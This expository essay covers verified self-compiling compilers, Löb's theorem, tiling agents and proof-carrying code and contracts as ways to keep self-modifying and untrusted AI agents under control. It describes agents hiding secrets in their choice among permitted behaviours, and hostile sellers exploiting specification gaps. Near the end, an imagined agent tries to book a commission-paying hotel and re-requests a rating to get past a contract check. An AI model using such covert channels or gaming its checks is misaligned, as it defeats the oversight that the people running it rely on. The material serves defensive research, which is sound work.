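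Hatta proposes extending reproducible builds to AI systems that modify themselves. The developer would keep a signed log of every change, including code and training data that the system generated, and any change to the training code would have to keep the next build reproducible. Hatta calls this last requirement an open research problem and knows of no system that clearly meets it. Even running a model reproducibly reduces throughput. He cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from a small language model in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%, and later work by others that reduced the loss to about 34%. Developers would still need separate evidence that a successor was safe, because the log would show only where it came from.

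### Freedom of choice and leaked secrets

Chlipala's challenge is to build a compiler that can compile itself, uses parallel computing on the scale of deep learning to decide how to optimise, and has a proof covering every requirement that turns out to matter. He considers large searches essential because engineers rarely find competitive designs directly. Verified compilers have so far searched relatively little and made little use of parallelism. Axon's certificates suggest how a proof could accommodate a much larger search, since only the winning candidate would need a certificate, however it was found.

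But the usual correctness theorem would not be enough. Chlipala first warns about nondeterminism, the freedom to choose among several acceptable outputs. In his example, the specification lets an email server list an employee's messages in any order. The server could then choose an order that depends on the contents of the boss's inbox, revealing a secret through a correct list.

A compiler has much more freedom than this because it needs room to optimise. Suppose a compiler serves many customers, and Alice submits the doubling program. The compiler could use addition if a certain bit of Bob's confidential source code is 0, and a shift if it is 1. Alice's program would work correctly either way, but anyone who looked at its instructions could learn Bob's bit.

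His second warning is about side channels, which are indirect ways a system leaks information. Consider a password check that deliberately compares every character, even after finding a wrong one. A compiler may change it to stop at the first mismatch, since the answer is the same. But the running time then shows how many characters of a guess were right, so an attacker can find the password one character at a time. Keeping the total time constant is not always enough, because another program on the same machine may be able to observe when memory changes. The compiler theorem above would permit this optimisation in any generation, since it does not cover running time.

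Axon had a simpler problem of this general kind. Rinard reports that a test found its compiler using a register that macOS reserves for itself. The formal model described the processor but not the operating system's rules, so a correctness proof could easily have missed the error.

### A menu of permitted behaviours

Chlipala's remedy is to specify a menu of deterministic behaviours, each of them safe, and require the system to commit to one. Let *p* be the information that may affect the output, such as Alice's source code, and let *s* be everything that should stay secret from her. An ordinary specification has this form:

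for every *p* and *s*, output(*p*, *s*) is in Allowed(*p*).

Here the system can make a different choice for each *s*. The menu version is stricter:

there is a function *f* on the menu such that, for every *p* and *s*, output(*p*, *s*) = *f*(*p*).

Now the same function *f* must work for every possible secret, so the output cannot vary with *s*. The compiler may still double a number by addition or by a shift, but Bob's code cannot influence that choice. To prevent timing leaks, the output that *f* determines must also include the running time and, if necessary, the sequence of memory accesses. Chlipala has worked on a proof of this kind, which shows that a compiler introduces no timing leaks because the behaviour of each run is determined only by non-secret data.

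In his words, a system with a well-designed menu "gets to surprise us exactly once". That is right for a single system, but if every generation may choose again, each one can surprise us. An agent that already knows a secret when it writes the next compiler could also encode the secret in its choice of function, and the output would still not vary with *s*. With 1,024 functions on the menu, each choice could convey up to ten bits. A small menu limits the leak, and requiring successors to keep the original choice would stop it from growing, but both also restrict improvement.

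The menu also constrains the parallel search. If the compiler takes whichever good candidate its processors find first, the result may depend on how busy the machine is with other customers' work. To avoid this, the compiler would have to examine a fixed set of candidates and break ties by a fixed rule, which would also make the build reproducible. But then a faster binary would no longer find better code from the same source. Someone would have to change the source to enlarge the search.

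Chlipala suggests that the idea might extend beyond compilers. For instance, one might know that every function on a menu respects human rights, even though the functions design factories in very different ways. For a compiler, the formal meaning of the source program determines which outputs belong on the menu. Nobody has an equally precise definition of respecting human rights, so writing that menu would be most of the work.

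### Attempts so far

Several groups have tackled parts of the challenge. Basis, a research organisation, has worked on AI-written verified compilers, a smaller problem that still seemed beyond the models of the time. Axon and CompCert4Lean have since shown that AI agents can write or port a verified compiler under human direction. Neither compiler can compile itself, because both are written in Lean but compile other languages.

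*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) is about CertiCoq, which compiles Rocq's own language and so avoids the mismatch that stops CompCert from compiling itself. A language model wrote the correctness proof for one of CertiCoq's translation steps, and the researchers wrote none of the proof code. Proofs cover a substantial part of the compiler, but not yet all of it.

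The most open-ended attempt is Solidus, a collaborative project that Paradigm announced in *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*. AI agents use Lean to build a verified compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. Strangers can contribute because a proof shows whether their code is correct. One of the project's first two tasks is to settle on a fixed definition of what Solidity programs mean, so that all contributors prove their work against the same one.

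## Why a proof-based agent cannot simply certify a successor as strong as itself

An AI agent may build a successor that decides what to do by proving statements. The agent then has to rely on proofs that the successor has not found yet. A verified compiler does not require this kind of trust, because it translates programs and nobody has to believe a statement just because the compiler proved it.

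Let T be a formal theory, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, that covers at least ordinary arithmetic. An agent P takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. P wants to hand over to a successor, P′, which has a faster processor but follows the same rule with the same theory. Switching on P′ is itself an action, so P must first prove that it is safe. The obvious argument goes like this:

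1. P′ takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action P′ takes is safe.

P can prove line 1 by examining the code of P′, but it cannot prove line 2, even if T is sound and everybody involved knows it.

P would not need line 2 if it could predict every action of P′ and prove each one safe, but then there would be little reason to build P′. In *Vingean Reflection*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent could reason reliably about successors far more intelligent than itself. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in more abstract terms.

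Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, also at MIRI, described the difficulty with line 2 in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. They called the agents they were looking for tiling agents, because each generation would repeat the design of the one before, like tiles on a floor.

### Löb's theorem

Write □A for the statement "T proves A". This is itself a statement of arithmetic, since one can encode statements and proofs as numbers. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

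if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

So T can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because checking a finite proof is a calculation that T can carry out.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because one can join a proof of A → B to a proof of A.
- T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact stated inside T.

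It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself. By a technique of Kurt Gödel's, one can write L so that T proves L is equivalent to □L → A. In words, L amounts to "if T proves L, then A". Now assume that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of the following:

1. L → (□L → A), by the choice of L.
2. □L → □(□L → A), by applying the first two facts to line 1.
3. □L → (□□L → □A), by applying the second fact again.
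4. □L → □A, because □L already gives □□L.
5. □L → A, by the assumption that □A → A.
6. L, because line 5 is equivalent to L.
7. □L, because T has just proved L.
8. A, from lines 5 and 7.

If T could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove its own soundness for every statement.

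Suppose T proves "if T proves that action *b* is safe, then *b* is safe". By Löb's theorem, T already proves that *b* is safe. P can therefore trust P′ only about actions that P could have proved safe without P′. If even one action open to P′ is unsafe, a sound T cannot prove line 2 for that action, and the obvious argument fails.

A gate that requires proof-carrying code avoids this because it receives the proof itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives the example of a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine cannot conclude that the statement is true, but it can fetch the proof and check it line by line. Checking the proof does not help if the proof is too long to write out, and it cannot help P, which has to decide about P′ before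 the proofs exist.

### Acting on "provable" as well as on "true"

Weaver considers a simple repair in which a machine that may act once it has proved A may also act once it has proved □A. The machine can then act on the assistant's report without having to infer A from it. But the repair does not cover every case where the machine ought to be able to act.

Suppose the machine may act if A(n) is true for every number n, where A(n) means "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that, for every n, it proves A(n). If n does not encode such a proof, a calculation confirms this, and if it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But T cannot prove "A(n) for every n", because that is the statement that T is consistent. If T is sound, it cannot prove □(A(n) for every n) either, so the simple repair does not apply. A similar gap arises if the machine proves only "A or □A". Either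 half ought to permit the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either one separately.

Deleting "provable" wherever it appears can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, ordinary arithmetic proves that if it can prove its own consistency, it can prove 0 = 1. Deleting both references to provability leaves "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", which roughly means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting a statement. One may infer "A is assertible" from A, but not in general the reverse, because that would bring back the obstacle from Löb's theorem. The enlarged theory can prove that everything it proves is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver then allows the machine to act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. If T proves each A(n), then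 each A(n) is assertible, and by one of Weaver's axioms so is "A(n) for every n". He proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged theory never makes a false arithmetic statement assertible.

The drawback is that the machine acts on some statements it cannot assert. When reasoning about assertibility, it also has to give up the rule that every statement is either true or false, because that rule would produce a contradiction.

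This solution covers only one statement at a time, but a machine that hands over control must approve every decision its successor will ever make. Weaver suggests reducing this problem to the easier one by letting the successor prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may change.

### A tower of theories

If the successor must be free to act, one option is to give it a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves A, then A", T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. Each theory can prove that the one below it is sound, and none has to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

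An agent that uses T₃ can switch on a successor that uses T₂. That successor can switch on one that uses T₁, which can switch on one that uses T₀. After these three handovers, the last agent can still act, but the tower has no weaker theory for it to trust. In general, a tower of *n* theories above T₀ allows *n* handovers. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) calls this arrangement descending trust and illustrates it with a tower that starts at T₁₀₀.

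An agent could also use a single theory that combines all the theories in the tower, and could then trust a successor that used T₁₀₀, T₁,₀₀₀ or any other. But it would have to choose one of these numbered theories for its successor, and each later successor would need a lower-numbered theory than the one before, as in the original tower.

Later generations can justify less, even if they have faster hardware. Suppose the agent G from earlier, which answers `unlock` if it finds a proof of its own safety, looks for proofs in T₀. An agent that uses T₁ can prove that G is safe because it can prove that T₀ is sound, but its successor, which uses T₀, cannot prove that G is safe. If the first agent had adopted G as part of its design, the successor might be unable to justify keeping it.

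### Towers without a bottom

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for the handovers to continue forever without the theories falling below a chosen strength. Weaver calls both constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he illustrates with a third construction.

Weaver adds names for an endless sequence of numbers, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because a sequence of whole numbers cannot decrease forever. But any proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the equations, and ordinary whole numbers can always satisfy those. For example, κ₁ = 3, κ₂ = 2, κ₃ = 1 and κ₄ = 0 satisfy the first three. So adding the equations to a consistent theory cannot produce a contradiction.

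The first agent may take an action if it can prove that, given the action, it is assertible that the agent achieves its goal, with "it is assertible that" repeated κ₁ times. The second agent follows the same rule with κ₂ repetitions, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. Suppose the first agent can prove that the second will act, and only under this rule. The first can then infer that whatever the second agent proves is assertible. This adds one repetition to the second agent's κ₂, which gives the κ₁ that the first agent needs to switch on the second. The second may switch on a third for the same reason. All of them use the same formal system.

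However, "κ₁ layers" no longer refers to a definite number. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and he doubts that the problem as posed has any standard solution.

A bottomless tower can also let an agent put off its task forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. It reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the goal will be achieved. It concludes that the goal will be achieved even if it does nothing today, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

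According to a list of open problems also titled *Vingean Reflection*, one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions, Marcello's Waterfall, has this flaw. Weaver's rule appears to have it too, since an agent can always satisfy the rule by switching on another agent that will do the same. The list mentions two constructions that avoid the paradox, a modified waterfall and model polymorphism.

### Model polymorphism

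Model polymorphism, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, also uses a number κ with no stated value, but here κ may be any ordinary whole number. A simplified version works as follows. Start with ordinary arithmetic, add the symbol κ, and call the enlarged theory U. For every statement φ(κ), U has the axiom

if κ > 0 and U proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

So when a successor proves something about κ, its parent may believe the same thing about κ − 1. An agent acts only if it can prove in U that the action keeps things safe for the next κ steps. Suppose it is considering whether to spend the next step switching on a successor that follows the same rule:

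- If κ = 0, there are no steps to cover and nothing to prove.
- If κ > 0, the agent proves that the handover step itself is safe. The successor will act only if U proves that its action is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, that action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Together with the handover, this makes κ steps.

The agent can therefore approve the successor, and the successor can approve another in the same way, without their theory ever getting weaker. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because U cannot prove that κ > 0. If U could prove this, it could apply the axiom to the statement 0 = 1, which does not mention κ, and prove its own consistency.

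People outside the system can see that U is sound for every value of κ. When κ = 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If U's axioms are true when κ = 5, for example, then so are its theorems, which makes the new axioms true when κ = 6. By induction, the new axioms hold for every whole number κ. People can conclude that the chain of successors stays safe for any number of steps, but the agent can prove only that the chain stays safe for κ steps.

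This also explains how model polymorphism prevents procrastination. The agent cannot rule out κ = 0, in which case it knows nothing about what its successor will achieve, so it cannot justify leaving the button for its successor to press.

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, one of CakeML's developers, tried to build a working example in HOL4's higher-order logic. Their test environment was Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The task was to construct a robot that could change itself into a provably safe robot with the same overall design. In that design, a sophisticated program that nobody needed to trust would suggest a command and a proof that the command was no worse than a default. A simple verifier would check the proof and use the default if it failed.

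By 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had formalised Botworld and designed the agent, but they had proved only part of its correctness, and the software library for model polymorphism was unfinished. One difficulty was the size of the proofs the agent itself had to produce. Each had to include a copy of the definition of Botworld, the function that scores outcomes, and the machinery for model polymorphism, all inside a copy of the logic. Their tools' running time grew faster than the number of definitions. They estimated that finishing the agent would take four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it relied on.

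In a 2019 interview with Creighton, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Kumar described the theorem about several steps of self-reflection as a massive undertaking. His team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype would need. AI provers have since become able to port a whole verified compiler from one proof assistant to another, so the labour may now be a much smaller obstacle. Model polymorphism would still apply only to agents that act on formal proofs.

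### Reasoning with probabilities

An agent that acts on probabilities does not need to prove that its successor is always right. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he did not show that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) presents some first theorems as mathematical sketches.

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. An agent's properties tile if it never prefers to change them. Some actions in their setup can modify the agent's later choices, but they assume that the environment rewards an agent for what it does and not for how it thinks. Under this assumption, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron so that it will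 turn left tomorrow does no better than one that only pretends to rewire itself and turns left tomorrow anyway.

If an agent chooses its whole plan at once, the theorem follows almost immediately. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. The two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers the self-modifying one. But this agent has worked out every later choice in advance, so it never faces the original problem of trusting a future version whose actions it cannot predict.

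An agent that makes one choice at a time has to trust its later choices, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. In Demski and colleagues' example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red now, even though pressing green twice would pay more. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself.

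Demski and colleagues therefore assume in their main theorem that such failures do not occur, and that each self-modification changes only one later choice and cannot cause further modifications. The agent knows the procedure by which it will make that choice, but not what it will choose, and it must still estimate the choice's value as accurately as if it knew. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and they admit that it comes close to breaking the Vingean principle. Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it could be indifferent. It would be just as reluctant to change a bad goal as a good one.

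Relaxing the strongest assumptions would require an account of how an agent estimates the results of calculations it has not finished. One starting point is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. For example, before calculating the billionth digit of π, it might reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten.

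An agent's probabilities usually count as rational if no bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that is certain to take its money. This test is too strict for calculations the agent hasn't finished, because a bookmaker who has already done them can always win. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker can exploit the agent easily, where "easily" depends on the betting strategy's complexity and how much computing it needs. Such an agent can reason about its own beliefs, and Kumar told Creighton that logical inductors might provide a satisfying form of self-referential reasoning.

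However, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and an updateless agent bases its decisions on them. Demski and colleagues propose extra conditions that might solve this problem, but they only conjecture that a tiling theorem would follow. Even with such a theorem, probabilistic trust would be a weaker guarantee than a proof. As with the classifiers that Scrivens studied, the chance of error would have to keep shrinking from one handover to the next.

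### Why the self-compiling compiler escapes

The self-compiling compiler also produces an endless series of successors, but Löb's theorem was not an obstacle for its developers. They prove a property of code in a fixed outside theory, such as the logic of HOL4, and the induction from one binary to the next never uses the step "this compiler has proved A, so A is true".

The developers rely on the soundness of HOL4's logic throughout, but nobody tries to prove it in HOL4. People accept it on other grounds, such as long experience and mathematical arguments that use stronger assumptions.

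A compiler could lose this advantage if it removed a safety check from a program whenever it found a proof in T that the check is unnecessary. To prove this compiler correct in T, one would have to prove in T that a check is unnecessary whenever T proves that it is. By Löb's theorem, a sound T cannot prove this for any check that is in fact necessary. Axon avoids the problem by, in effect, taking a single step down the tower. Its certificates use a much simpler system than Lean's logic, and Lean can prove that simpler system sound.

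The same approach works for an agent if people choose the theory T and the checker, and the agent cannot replace either. The agent may then freely improve the program that searches for actions and proofs. No generation has to prove that T is sound, because the people who chose T have already decided to rely on it.

### Whether real systems will meet the obstacle

The obstacle may matter less in practice because AI agents based on language models do not choose their actions by proving theorems. MIRI conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. It defended studying proof-based agents, arguing that proofs were the best available formal model of abstract reasoning and might lead to insights about more realistic agents. Kumar and Fallenstein also thought the problem seemed to generalise beyond formal logic.

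*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem extends to standard logics of knowledge and belief. Logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and the usual logics of belief assume that an agent never believes a contradiction. The facts behind Löb's theorem still hold in these logics when □A means "the agent knows A" or "the agent believes A". If the agent can also form self-referential sentences like L, the derivation above leads to a contradiction. Many models in game theory, computer science and philosophy use these logics, so those models cannot describe an agent that reasons fully about itself. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the contradiction. This is good evidence that the difficulty is not limited to theorem provers, but the result concerns idealised models of agents, and a language model can keep working even if its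 beliefs are inconsistent.

Requiring a safety proof for every proposed change is enough for most changes. But if a change replaces the part of the agent that approves later changes, the proof has to cover everything the new part will approve. If the new part approves whatever T proves safe, the proof requires line 2 again. The obstacle therefore matters in practice for designs such as the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

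People who take the obstacle seriously also point to the number of changes an agent might make. An agent that modifies itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error each time, would make about a thousand serious errors on average. Ordinary engineering judgement can rarely justify putting the risk of a single change much below one in a million, so an agent might need proofs to stay reliable.

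That is a strong argument for proofs, but not for having the agent certify its own logic. With a fixed checker, all billion changes could come with proofs, and Löb's theorem would not block any of them. However, the agent could never adopt a stronger theory or a better checker on its own authority. People would have to approve those changes, and they might prefer to keep that decision.

### When Löb's theorem helps agents cooperate

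Löb's theorem can also make trust possible between agents that read each other's source code. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

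Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that play this game in a 2014 paper on robust cooperation. One of them, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if proves("opponent cooperates with FairBot"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. If they tried to predict each other by simulation, each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. But let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot":

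1. If T proves C, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so C is true. In symbols, □C → C.
2. T can prove line 1, because it follows from FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves C.
4. FairBot finds a proof of C and cooperates.

P needs □A → A (if A is provable, then A is true) for every action of its successor, but has no way to prove it. FairBot needs this implication for only one statement, and its code makes the implication true for that statement.

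The two programs don't have to be identical. Suppose different programmers write F₁ and F₂, each of which cooperates if T proves that the other does. Let A be "both cooperate". If T proves A, then it proves that each program cooperates, so the other does too. Hence □A → A, and Löb's theorem gives A. Earlier programs for this game cooperated only after checking that the opponent's text matched their own, a check that fails if somebody renames a variable.

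FairBot is also hard to exploit. It cooperates only if T proves that its opponent will cooperate, so if T is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

The same reasoning can produce harmful behaviour. Consider an agent that answers `unlock` if it can prove that it will answer `unlock`, and otherwise answers `wait 1`. This agent unlocks, even though nothing else favours that answer. T can verify from the code that if T proves the agent unlocks, then the agent does unlock. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that the agent unlocks, so it does. The designer of a gate should be careful about any rule that depends on what the gate can prove about its own decision.

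FairBot as written cannot be a practical program, because if no proof exists, its search never ends and it never defects. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and computing time. His version of FairBot checks every proof up to a fixed length and defects if it finds none that works. The usual argument no longer applies directly, since the proof that FairBot cooperates might be longer than the limit. Critch showed that if the limit is large enough, a short enough proof exists, so two such programs find it and cooperate. This still requires a reliable way to check that the source code each program reads is the code the other is running, and Thompson's corrupted compiler shows how the two can differ.

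## Accepting code and actions from an agent one does not trust

An agent that receives a program and runs it on its own machine has an easier task than FairBot, because it can check the exact copy it will run. It may still have no reason to trust the sender, which could be a rival's agent or one that an attacker has taken over.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a host computer can use a proof from the sender to establish that an untrusted program is safe to run. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee) applies the idea to programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, where a single bad memory access can crash the whole machine.

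### The recipient chooses the theorem

An exchange of proof-carrying code goes like this:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The sender writes a program, compiles it to machine code, and proves that the code obeys the policy. It sends the code and the proof, along with an invariant for each loop.
3. The recipient runs a tool called a verification condition generator on the code. The tool outputs a mathematical statement that, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
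4. The recipient checks that the supplied proof is a valid proof of exactly this statement.
5. If it is, the recipient runs the code, with no further checks along the way.

Step 3 is essential because a sender that could supply both the statement and the proof could attach a valid proof about a harmless program to a harmful one. Deriving the statement from the code also protects against tampering. If somebody alters the code in transit, either the old proof no longer matches the statement or the altered code still obeys the policy.

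Suppose the program receives an array `a` of `n` numbers, where `n` is at least 0, and the policy is that it may read `a[i]` only if 0 ≤ i < n. The sender offers this program, shown here in readable form instead of machine code:

```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
return total
```

The sender's invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n, which should hold every time the program reaches the `while` test. The generator outputs three conditions:

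- At the start: if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n.
- At the read: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n.
- After each pass: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.

All three are simple facts about whole numbers, and together they cover arrays of every length. The invariant has to allow `i = n` because `i` reaches `n` after the last pass. The loop test then fails, so the program reads nothing.

The recipient doesn't have to trust the invariant either. If the sender claimed that `i` is always 0, the third condition would require 0 + 1 = 0, which can't be proved. If the program contained the common mistake `while i <= n`, the second condition would become "if 0 ≤ i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n". This is false when i = n, so a sound checker would reject any supposed proof of it.

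However, the policy covers only memory. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, and so does one that keeps reading the first number of a non-empty array forever.

The receiver has to trust the proof checker, the generator and the model of the processor. Andrew Appel asked who verifies the verifier in a 2001 paper whose abstract appears in *PCC Reading List*. In his version, foundational proof-carrying code, the sender proves safety directly from a definition of the machine's instructions, so the receiver no longer has to trust the generator.

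### What signatures and sandboxes leave open

Most downloaded software today comes with a digital signature instead of a proof. The signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved this exact file. Chlipala, in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, points out that the holder may be malicious, hacked, or honestly mistaken. His example is event-stream, a popular JavaScript package. A new maintainer, whose signature would have been genuine, took it over and slipped in a vulnerability that appeared only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin.

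A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program can do while it runs. For the summing program, it could compare `i` with `n` before every read and halt the program if `i` is out of range. This requires no proof, which is a large practical advantage. But the comparisons take time, and the recipient learns of the mistake only when the program stops, perhaps halfway through an important job. Chlipala adds that a sandbox cannot show that a program's answers are right and usually does not block leaks through side channels such as timing.

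A proof can rule out wrong answers and timing leaks before the code runs, but only if the policy and the model of the machine cover them. A proof of the memory policy above would rule out neither. When the stakes are high, it makes sense to run even proved code in a sandbox, which may catch an error that the model of the machine left out.

### Certified and certifying compilers

Often the sender has proved something about its source code, but the recipient runs machine code. Chlipala describes two kinds of compiler that extend the sender's guarantee to the machine code. A certified compiler, such as CompCert, comes with one proof that all its translations are correct. A certifying compiler translates the proof together with the program, so every program it produces has its own proof.

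The difference matters if the recipient distrusts the sender. The recipient cannot reliably tell from machine code which compiler produced it, so they would have to take the sender's word that it came from CompCert. To rely on CompCert's theorem without trusting the sender, they would have to get the source code and compile it themselves. With a certifying compiler, the recipient needs only the machine code and the proof, and can reject unsafe output even if the compiler is full of bugs or the sender deliberately corrupted it.

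However, certifying compilers often prove much less. Some preserve a program's types (labels that classify values as numbers, memory addresses and so on) through every stage of compilation to typed assembly language. A simple algorithm can then confirm that the program never uses a number as an address. But the program could still pass this check if the compiler had mistakenly turned an addition into a subtraction, an error that CompCert's theorem rules out. Axon combines the two approaches, with a certificate for each optimisation and a verified checker.

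### A market in improvements

Chlipala expects AI agents to improve themselves alongside other agents, including competitors. He compares this with bacteria, which can pass genes directly to one another. One agent might discover a better way to schedule jobs and sell it to its rivals, who could copy the module into their own software. People take years to learn a skill, partly because they have to judge what to believe and fit it into what they already know. Proof checking could make that judgment almost instant. Chlipala imagines a global market in which agents try different approaches and sell their best results, even to buyers with good reason to distrust them.

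A small market in proofs already exists. TheoremMarketplace offers bounties for theorems through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can release money automatically. Buyers post the theorem they want proved, so they know what they will get. TheoremMarketplace is one of the services that use *SafeVerify*, a tool that checks whether a file of Lean code or proofs matches a given specification and guards against tricks such as adding extra axioms.

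A buyer of improvements also has to write such a theorem, and Chlipala warns that choosing the right specification is still hard. Suppose an agent wants a faster routine for sorting its customers by age. If it asks only for memory safety, a routine that returns the list unsorted will pass. If it asks only for a list in increasing order, a routine that always returns an empty list will pass. Requiring the same customers in increasing order of age rules out both. But the seller's routine can still put customers of the same age in any order, and it could use that freedom to encode a secret, just as Chlipala's email server could. The buyer should therefore specify the order of ties as well. It should also set a limit on the running time, since nothing so far requires the new routine to be faster than the old one.

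These gaps in the specification are more dangerous in a market than within one company, because a hostile seller may search for them, while a colleague has no reason to write a sorting routine that returns an empty list. Sorting is also among the easiest software tasks to specify. An agent trying to buy a better image classifier would have no comparable definition of the right answer.

Payment is another difficulty. The buyer has to see the code to check the proof, but once it has the code it may refuse to pay, so the seller will not want to deliver first.

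### Proving each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) addresses the payment problem by having a neutral system hold the money until the agent proves it has done the work. It also applies Necula's idea to actions. Nobody can prove that an agent based on a language model will always behave well, but the agent can supply a proof with each action.

In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every instant:

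- The agent commits at most 2,000 EUR, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt, and both sides agree beforehand to accept them. The goal is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. If the agent proves it has reached the goal, the agency receives 300 EUR, separate from the travel budget. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 EUR back.

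The agency's agent works inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds the 300 EUR and the passport. Both sides can inspect its software and confirm that this is the software running. The agent can affect the outside world only by calling the tools in the contract, and must send a Lean proof with every call.

Like Necula's recipient, the Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove. It uses the clauses, the agent's current view of the situation, and a model of the tool. The model describes every state that could arise during the call, including partial results, failures and changes from outside. The agent's obligation is to prove that

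for every state *s* that satisfies the clauses and matches the agent's view, the model allows at least one state during the call, and every state it allows satisfies the clauses.

Without the words "at least one", the agent could make a call that the model does not cover and prove nothing about its effects. For such a call, the model would allow no states, so all of them would trivially satisfy the clauses.

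For the budget, the obligation turns out to be simple. The payment tool records the full amount as committed before it instructs the payment provider. If the agent has already committed *b* euros and wants to commit another *q*, it has to prove that

*b* + *q* ≤ 2,000.

It can therefore book one night at 900 EUR and two at 500 EUR, which takes the total to 900 EUR, then 1,400 EUR, then 1,900 EUR. It could not then add a 150 EUR excursion, because the total would be 2,050 EUR.

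Ciliberto and colleagues contrast this with a fixed rule that no night may cost more than 600 EUR. That rule also protects the budget, since three nights could cost at most 1,800 EUR, but it rejects the 900 EUR room even though the whole trip is within budget. They prove that no safe rule using the same view and models can permit a call for which the obligation is false. But an ordinary program could calculate *b* + *q* and compare it with 2,000 without a proof. Accepting proofs permits more calls than such a program only when a clause is too hard for the program to decide, and none of the travel clauses is. The Airlock's advantage here is that nobody has to work out the rule from the contract by hand.

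### What happens when the agent misbehaves

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an imagined session. The agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the call has no valid proof and the Airlock rejects it. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It tries again for a higher rating and gets the same 5 from the record. It then books Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8.

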